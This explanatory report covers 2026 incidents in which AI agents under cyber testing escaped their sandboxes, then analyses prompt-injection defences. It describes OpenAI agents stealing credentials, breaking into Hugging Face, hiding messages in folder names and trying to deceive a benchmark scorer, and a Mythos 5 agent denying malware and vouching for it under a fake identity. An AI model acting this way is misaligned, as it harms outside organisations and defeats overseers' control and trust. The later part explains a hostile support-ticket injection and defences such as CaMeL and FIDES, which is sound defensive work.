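The agents gained more credentials from each compromised worker. By 21:06 on 11 July they had a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories, a key for its virtual private network (VPN) and a working token for its internal messaging platform. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers administered together. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 destinations. Early on 12 July, agents started a container with access to the whole host machine in one connected cluster and created another container in a second cluster.

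OpenAI says that less than 13 hours passed between the first command on one worker and administrative and host-level access across several clusters. OpenAI's summary uses the term "administrator-equivalent", but for the cluster that the agent entered around midnight, the detailed account describes read-only access to an inventory. Agents also created containers elsewhere, which is better evidence that they could change Hugging Face's systems.

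The VPN key made other stolen credentials more useful. A VPN puts a remote machine on a company's internal network, and Hugging Face had network-level protections around its code repositories. At 22:59 on 12 July, agents enrolled the container at Modal in Hugging Face's VPN. About two hours later they downloaded private source code through it. On 13 July an agent changed a private code repository, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automated build, but the change never reached production. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which lists the last recovered action at 14:14 that day.

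The companies do not always name the control that failed, so several entries in the last column are inferences from how the step worked.

| Date (2026) | Credential gained | Boundary crossed | Control that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | None new: agents already had a shared login to the package store | From one isolated run to another | Separate logins and separate storage for each run |
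| 26 May | Six exposed Hugging Face user tokens | From OpenAI's test environment to users' accounts at Hugging Face | A web service limited to reading; revocation of leaked tokens |
| 26 June | Administrator token for the package store | From using the store to controlling it | Proper checking of a token's signature before renewal |
| 8 July | None: agents exploited a flaw in the rebuilt store | From the test environment to the public internet | Egress control that also covered the store |
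| 9 July | API key for a customer's application at Modal | From the internet to a container rented by another organisation | A login requirement and stronger isolation of submitted code |
| 9 July | Leaked login for a user of Organization 1 | From the internet to an outside storage account | Revocation of the leaked login |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user tokens with write access | From the internet to users' accounts at Hugging Face | Scanning of public datasets for secrets, followed by revocation |
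| 11 July, morning | Production credentials in a worker's settings | From a user's upload to Hugging Face's production system | Isolated processing, with no lasting secrets on the worker |
| 11 July, afternoon and evening | Temporary cloud credentials, code key, VPN key, messaging token | From one worker to the host machine and connected services | Least privilege for the worker's own account |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | Secret for the cluster access tool | From one cluster to others | Keeping that secret out of the worker's reach |
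| 12 July, morning | Token forged with Hugging Face's signing material | From production systems to a user's private file | Isolation of signing keys from ordinary workloads |
| 12 July, late evening | None new: agents used the VPN key from the day before | From an outside container to the internal network | Approval of each device before it joins the VPN |
| 13 July | Signing key of OpenAI's package store | From ordinary use of the rebuilt store to administrator access | Isolation of the key from code that the store runs |

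### How findings passed between separate runs

After the rebuild, agents sent messages by creating folders in the store and putting the text in the folders' names. They began each name with the same two letters, probably so that messages would appear ahead of ordinary entries. To share a longer file, an agent split it across hundreds or thousands of such names.

Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to a single agent, which posted its first message on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with an exercise. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest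 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted a task often passed parts of it to others. They agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action to avoid disrupting each other's work, but this sometimes failed and they came into conflict.

The board let agents benefit from intrusions they had taken no part in. Hugging Face's production credentials were on the board twenty-six minutes after the first worker disclosed its settings. An agent in a separate run used one of them to obtain cloud storage credentials, then reported that these worked too. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. When an agent reproduced the file-disclosure attack and posted its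 version, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and turned to Hugging Face.

Messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 13 July, agents stole the rebuilt store's signing key. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key and the code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used them to make themselves a new administrator token without stealing the key again. Whoever restarts the tests after stopping a run therefore also has to clear whatever its agents left in shared storage.

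### Why each weakness looked minor

A reviewer could have defended most of these arrangements individually, but each relied on another control to contain the damage, and the agents kept finding ways around that control. A login for installing packages seems harmless, and sharing it saves work. The package store needs outside access, and the agents were not supposed to control it. A leaked Hugging Face token exposes only one user's account. A worker has to read files and hold a few credentials to process datasets.

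Persistence helped the agents a great deal. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but together they gave the agents a way in. Hugging Face's engineers said that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A weakness that a human intruder would find too tedious to exploit may therefore need as much attention as an obvious one.

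Security specialists disagree about how new the attack was. OpenAI emphasises the unknown flaws that the agents discovered and describes the systems they attacked as hardened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials, and that the remedies are the familiar ones of least privilege and short-lived credentials. The record supports SANS's account of events inside Hugging Face, where the agents mostly used credentials that its systems accepted. OpenAI's account fits the escape better, because the agents used a flaw in the rebuilt store, and shorter-lived credentials would not have closed that route.

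### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. In its 16 July disclosure, the company correctly described the intruder as an autonomous agent system but said it did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

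At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package store. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They broke out of a container belonging to the store, gained administrator rights over a cluster, and read 956 secrets stored in a cloud service, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

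On 20 July, a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and told Hugging Face, so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that were no longer valid. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and has since rebuilt the isolation of its research systems and written stricter rules for escalating alerts.

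There may also have been an earlier warning, on 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts that day and used them to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to test for weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report mentions only one exposed token and a search for a file that day. The researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that it did not show a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

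Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this in May could have prevented the July intrusion, but detection would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests or separated the agents. When OpenAI's staff caught the agents on 27 June, they identified what the agents were doing and let the run continue.

### What the agents took and what they left intact

At Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for production databases, several cloud environments, the VPN and the messaging platform, along with dozens of API keys for other companies' services. They also used Hugging Face's public pages to move what they had taken. In one case, an agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

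Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its site). It also checked its software packages and container images and found them clean. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The agents compromised a customer's container on Modal, but not Modal's platform itself. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of one account. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said in its July update that the agents had used four accounts at four outside services. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package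 store with their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any internal system had downloaded or run it.

The companies' descriptions of the customer data do not match exactly. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI lists a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account, a smaller private CyberGym archive and rows from private datasets. OpenAI also describes CyberGym containers within its ExploitGym runs, so the two benchmarks are connected and the companies may be describing some of the same material. Neither has published a list that would show whether they are.

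### Where the investigations differ

Some differences come from what each investigator could observe. Hugging Face described a single agent or agent system because it saw actions arriving from many short-lived environments and could not see the board inside OpenAI. Its log begins at 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI's first record of an agent running code in the container at Modal and two days before the first disclosure from a Hugging Face worker. The earlier start need not contradict OpenAI's account, because Hugging Face built its log partly from records of the Modal container. According to the passage that Schneier quotes, these records included evaluation submissions as well as commands.

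Hugging Face also revised its account of how the agents got in. Its first disclosure described both dataset flaws as ways to run code. In the later version that Shivam summarises, one flaw let the agents read files and the other let them run commands. This matches OpenAI's account.

The accounts differ more on the agents' purpose. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could deceive it. Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of this wider effort to cheat. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is better supported because they could read the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions.

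Their investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could remove non-public information from the published text, and gave the investigators about $400,000 in computing credits but did not pay them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They estimate that their transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The figure of 700 attackers includes agents that may have joined only briefly, so it is a better measure of how widely the attack spread among the agents than of how many it needed.

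## Why do agents cross boundaries that nobody told them to cross?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the answers to their test. Each ExploitGym exercise requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right one. However, they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Much of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went largely into getting past this check, which OpenAI had not included, as far as the investigators know.

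This mistake explains why the agents kept going once they had the flags, but not why they were willing to break into another company's systems to get past a scorer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which agents being tested went after real targets. Between them they have suggested several causes: tasks with no legitimate solution, training that rewarded shortcuts, persistence, messages from other agents, unclear limits, and missing safeguards. Several can apply to the same incident, and some have much better evidence than others.

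### Tasks with no legitimate solution

ExploitGym warned that some of its exercises might be impossible, since a flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way in. OpenAI checked its own records and found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, despite many attempts. These make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

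The link is strong, but difficulty may not fully explain it. An agent that solves its exercise stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board. An impossible task was also not enough to make an agent join. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and about 1,200 used the main board. If OpenAI spread the runs evenly over the exercises, several thousand agents faced an unsolved one, and most of them never posted.

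AISI's incident gives a partial check on this explanation. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, or simulated networks, and let the agents use the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In some runs, faulty instructions from AISI led the agents to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents also went out of bounds with correct instructions, so blocked tasks seem to make crossings more likely but don't seem to be necessary for them.

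### What training rewarded

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During its investigation, it found that it had rewarded some agents that broke out of their tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the library, and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrative rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which training also reinforced.

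OpenAI then searched the written reasoning of agents from earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Over part of one run that helped produce the persistent research model, agents also probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data an agent was not meant to share, rose sharply.

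OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first message board and the package store's route to the internet. The model could have learned then that the store was useful for both messaging and internet access, which would help explain how quickly its agents rebuilt a board in July.

This evidence is consistent with the view that training taught agents to look for ways out, but it does not prove it. OpenAI searched its own records with hindsight, and it reported no comparison run in which such shortcuts went unrewarded. A model that becomes more capable during training will also find more shortcuts, whether or not it becomes more inclined to look for them. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack, but outsiders cannot tell whether the research model's agents were more inclined to join, because they do not know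 how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

OpenAI also points out that people often want an agent to find an efficient shortcut. Rewarding an unexpected solution can therefore be correct in one exercise and harmful in another, and the designers of the exercises have to distinguish the two cases across a very large number of runs.

### Persistence and other agents' messages

OpenAI varied how much reasoning it allowed each agent, and it allowed some far more than its public products offer. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Because OpenAI set the allowances, this evidence is closer to an experiment than the comparison between tasks is, but the cause is still unclear. A long run may make an agent less likely to respect the limits as more legitimate methods fail, or it may just give the agent more chances to find the message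 board.

Operators sometimes ask agents to be persistent. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes instructions in which AISI told agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try other methods and tools. This is ordinary advice for a hacking exercise, and a human contestant would take it to mean other methods within the exercise.

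Messages from other agents help explain how the Hugging Face attack grew. Agents that found the message board reasoned that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, risking failure, because this would trigger a hidden test that sent the others information about the scorer. The messages did not persuade every agent. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided to stay away, according to an extract quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

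Something similar happened publicly, on a smaller scale, in AISI's runs. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) describes one result in a post about tests run by outside partners. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could read it, which let Sol benefit from an earlier run that was supposed to be separate.

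Persuasion cannot explain how this started, because the first agent to post on a board had nobody to persuade it. In OpenAI's July runs, that agent had decided its exercise could not be solved legitimately and was asking for help.

### Unclear limits and missing safeguards

All of these incidents occurred in tests with some of the usual protections off. The usual protections include cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The table also includes incidents in exercises set up by Irregular, a security testing company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the ones that involved its Claude models.

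| Test | Protections off or absent | Internet access | What the operator had told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Cyber classifiers, the instructions used in products, automatic review of risky actions | Blocked until agents broke out | To break into a program through a specified flaw |
| AISI's cyber ranges, July | Cyber classifiers | Open on purpose | Which networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, but not how it could use the internet |
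| Anthropic's models in Irregular's exercises, from April | Classifiers and monitoring for misuse; safety training remained | Open by mistake | That it was in a simulation with no internet access |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's exercises | Reduced safeguards, which OpenAI does not list | Open by mistake | That it had no internet access |

Poor instructions contributed to at least some of these cases. AISI had not thought it needed to tell models with safety training to leave real people alone. Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the flag, and it thinks stating the scope clearly would probably have kept them off the internet.

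After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. When it replaced the brief, generic instructions used for research models with a product's own instructions and scaffolding, the rate fell in some cases to less than 1 per cent of what it had been. If this result holds up, an operator could prevent most of these attempts without retraining the model.

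There are good reasons to wait for more detail before relying on this result. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe its best result. It gives only the relative change, so a reader cannot tell whether attempts were common or already rare to begin with. In one passage of its report, OpenAI says it used the scaffolding of ChatGPT, and in another it says it used that of Codex, its coding agent. It also changed the instructions and the scaffolding together, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

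OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer on records of the attack. The reviewer is a second model that examines risky actions before an agent takes them, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew those runs contained an attack. An agent that knew about the reviewer might also have acted differently, especially since these agents had worked hard to deceive a scorer.

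### Could the agents have known that the targets were real?

An agent may believe its target is simulated, or it may know the target is real but believe it has permission. Either belief would make an intrusion less troubling than if the agent knew the target was real and off limits. The agents' beliefs differ a good deal across the cases.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had broken out of their environment to reach the internet. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope, so ignorance does not explain what they did.

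Anthropic's models started from false information. The company reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Each model was looking for a flag on a fictional network, and Anthropic had told it that everything was simulated. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a convincing website was weak evidence that the model had left the simulation. Stronger evidence turned up as the runs went on, and the three models involved responded to it differently:

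- Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. In four runs it failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company, and got in through basic weaknesses. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it came to recognise that the system was real, and it carried on each time. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.
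- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public index, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then talked itself out of this, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment.
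- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials from an exposed debugging page. It later noticed that the application ran in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

All three could have worked out that their targets were real, because each did so at some point or came close. Mythos 5 had especially good clues. It needed an email account to publish its package, and it spent some time trying to get, and even pay for, a phone number to open one. Few designers would build a simulation that elaborate. Anthropic accepts that this behaviour fell short, whatever the model believed.

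OpenAI's incident at Irregular resembles the Opus 4.7 case. The name of a fictional target again matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model exploited the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. OpenAI describes this as a mistake about what was simulated and does not mention the model noticing that the site was real. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same test environment.

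The AISI case is the hardest to judge. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, Mythos 5 denied it and used a second invented identity to vouch for the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of its reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second identity's comment so that the two comments would not look coordinated. A maintainer rejected the change.

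AISI says it cannot be certain when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. Planning to deceive somebody does not settle this, because a model might also plan to deceive a character in a game. The instructions are better evidence, because they named the networks the agents were to attack, and GitHub was not one of them. Mythos 5 could therefore have known that the project was out of scope even if it doubted that the maintainers existed.

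### Training, isolation or both

Some people who have studied these incidents see them mainly as failures of isolation. Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no network restrictions on agents whose safety filters were off, and he found the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising". Anthropic describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" means scaffolding). The Irregular cases support this view best. Models from two companies attacked real sites after someone mistakenly connected their exercises to the internet. Closing that connection would have protected the sites regardless of what the models had learned.

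Anthropic has an interest in this classification, since customers may worry less about a badly connected test than about a badly trained model. Its own account also complicates the argument, because the connection was open in all six runs but only the research model stopped when it identified where it was.

Others give more weight to the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Hugging Face case supports this view, because OpenAI had isolation in place and the agents found unknown flaws to get through it. AISI's experience also supports it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and now says it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as the models improved.

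OpenAI and AISI treat their incidents as failures of both containment and model behaviour. OpenAI is rebuilding its network isolation and changing what it rewards in training. AISI is restricting internet access and studying the models' behaviour, and it says containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. Blaming both is the most convincing of the three positions, because training affects how often an agent tries to cross a boundary and isolation affects how often it succeeds. The Hugging Face intrusion required both to fail. Weak isolation explains more of the Irregular cases, although it does not easily explain Opus 4.7's decision to carry on.

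Researchers could test how much each factor contributes by changing one at a time. They could take versions of a model saved before and after it was rewarded for shortcuts, and run both in the same environment. If both crossed the boundary equally often, those rewards would not be the cause. Researchers could also keep the model fixed and remove the impossible exercises, shorten the runs, separate the agents, or state the limits clearly, and see which change made the most difference.

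Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to do this for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI shut down the research model afterwards, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and their agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Readers on LessWrong criticised both restrictions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to find the motives behind them and the training that produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review the investigations.

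AISI's September simulation comes closest to such a comparison so far, because it put different models through the same test. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, carried out these attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. So the model clearly matters, but a more capable model may carry out more attacks because it is better at them, even if it is no more willing to try.

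### What the tests say about products

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as gaining excessive access or getting around controls. This finding and AISI's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because AISI was looking for one kind of attack in a simulation and OpenAI tested something closer to ordinary work. A model can improve in one setting while getting worse in the other, so neither result is a good guide to the other setting.

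Agents also cross boundaries during ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from a company that sells software security tools, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat program. In another, it got past an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, despite having fewer overall. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 600 serious flags, a small proportion but still a large number for the organisations affected.

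AISI says there is no clear sign of behaviour like its July incident outside testing. Public products have filters, monitoring and more careful instructions, and most users do not ask them to hack anything, so the test results are a poor estimate of how often a deployed agent will break into another company. These differences from the tests are less reassuring about an agent that finds a password and uses it to finish an office task, because a filter built to catch hacking requests may not flag an ordinary login.

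OpenAI's reduction to under 1 per cent came from the instructions and scaffolding in its own product. A company that connects the same model to its own database usually writes its own instructions and scaffolding, so it cannot assume the same result. It will also give its agent impossible tasks without meaning to. In the pump example, an expired login, a missing file or a complaint with no serial number could leave the agent with no permitted way to finish the report.

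## How can an agent with valid access be turned against its user?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do serious damage if an outsider influences how it uses them. The problem is older than AI agents. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a computer can run, had destroyed its owner's billing records about eleven years earlier.

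Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing data.

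Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could not block all writes to the system directory, because some users had legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating every time somebody added a sensitive file. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

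The problem generally arises when one party chooses the target of an operation, another supplies the authority for it, and the system checks only the authority. GNU's short reference entry *confused deputy* says it can result from separating designation (naming an object) from authorization. OpenAI's package store had the same weakness in July 2026.

### A hostile support ticket

Prompt injection makes an AI agent a confused deputy. Suppose the wholesaler puts an agent in charge of its support inbox. The agent reads tickets, looks up customers' records and sends replies, and it needs all of these permissions to do the job. A ticket arrives that complains about a late delivery. It also contains text, written to look like an instruction from the wholesaler, that tells the agent to find another customer's order history and mail it to an outside address. If the agent complies, it makes three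 calls:

1. It reads the ticket. The ticket system accepts its token, because the agent may read every ticket.
2. It reads the other customer's order history. The database accepts its token, because the agent may look up any customer.
3. It mails the order history to the address in the ticket. The mail server accepts its token, because customers write from all sorts of addresses.

Nobody stole a credential and every login check gave the correct result, but the wholesaler never agreed to disclose one customer's orders to another. The person who wrote the ticket chose the records and the recipient, while the authority came from the wholesaler. Neither the database nor the mail server could have caught the problem alone, because the database had no information about where the records would go next and the mail server had none about where the text had come from.

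An agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler. The compiler took hostile input only as a file name, and that input could change only where the output went. An agent can take hostile input from anything it reads, including a database record that somebody planted months earlier, and that input can change both which tools the agent uses and what it does with them.

### Requests that carry their own permission

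Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give their holder the right to use it. Under this design, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, even if they knew the file's name.

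The wholesaler could apply this to its support agent. When the agent opened a customer's ticket, the surrounding software would give it one capability to read that customer's record and another to reply to that customer's registered address. The hostile text could still name a different customer, but the agent could not read that other customer's record. Tokens with narrowed authority apply much the same idea between companies.

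Capabilities worked for the compiler because its programmer had decided in advance which one each part of the code would use. An agent makes this decision while it runs, and the text it reads can influence the choice. Suppose a manager asks an agent to review two customers' accounts and write to each of them. The agent needs capabilities for both records and both addresses. Hostile text in one customer's file could cause it to send that customer the other's figures, and every capability it used would be valid. Capabilities limit what a misled agent can reach, but they do not ensure that it sends each record to the right address.

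### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and who may see it. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to apply it to an agent:

1. The software labels data as it arrives. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.
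2. The software carries the labels through every computation. If it derives a result z from x and y, it computes the new label as ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. A result with any untrusted input is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If A, B and C may read x, and B, C and D may read y, then only B and C may read z.
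3. The software checks the labels before each tool call. For an action with real consequences, such as a payment, it requires both the decision to act and the details of the action to be trusted. For a message, it requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the contents.

Language models complicate the middle step, because the software cannot reliably determine which parts of a conversation affected the model's answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of everything in the conversation.

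The ticket is untrusted, and only its author and the support staff may read it. The order history is trusted, and only the other customer and the support staff may read it. Once both are in the conversation, anything the agent writes is untrusted, and only the support staff may read it. Both rules therefore block the message to the outside address, regardless of how the attacker worded the ticket.

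The same rules would block much legitimate work. Reading any ticket makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the agent could not then issue a refund the customer was owed. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Both build on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which a planning model calls tools without reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no access to tools.

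### How CaMeL and FIDES work

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, in which the planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program before it receives any data. A custom interpreter runs the program, sending outside text to the quarantined model when the program requires it, tracking the origin of each value, and checking security policies at each tool call. For the support inbox, the program might fetch the ticket, fetch its author's record, have the quarantined model draft a reply, and send the reply to the registered address. A malicious ticket could corrupt the draft, but it could not add a step that looks up another customer.

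*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that outside data may affect which of a program's existing branches runs but cannot create a new one.

CaMeL's design prevents it from planning around information it has not read yet. If a user asks an agent to deal with everything on a to-do list, the planning model has to write the program without seeing the list. It also has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so somebody has to document the output format in advance.

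FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is more flexible. It shows the planning model a tool's result unless that would make the conversation's label stricter, in which case it stores the result under a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation takes on the stricter label, and the policies may block later actions.

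FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, which leaves an attacker almost no room to insert instructions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still have large consequences. If the question is whether a draft has approval for external release, the answer determines whether confidential data leave the company. The system therefore also has to check that the source of the answer has the authority to approve the release.

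### What the two designs block and lose

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases they considered misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its policy checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, and none did with the checks on.

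AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. The researchers discount such cases when, for example, the attack changed the wording of some text but not the agent's actions. That is fair if the policies are meant to control actions, but an altered summary can still mislead its reader.

The checks also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. This table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

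| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES's policies block these tasks by design because the file is untrusted, so a better model would not help. FIDES failed other tasks because GPT-4o confused the variable names or opened untrusted data that it did not need. These failures should become rarer as models improve. With o1, a model trained to reason at more length, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are now old, so the table probably understates what FIDES could do today.

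A few tasks that the policies should have blocked succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts and never opened the untrusted description fields, so the conversation stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change. This broke no rule, but an agent that ignores the descriptions could easily miss fraud.

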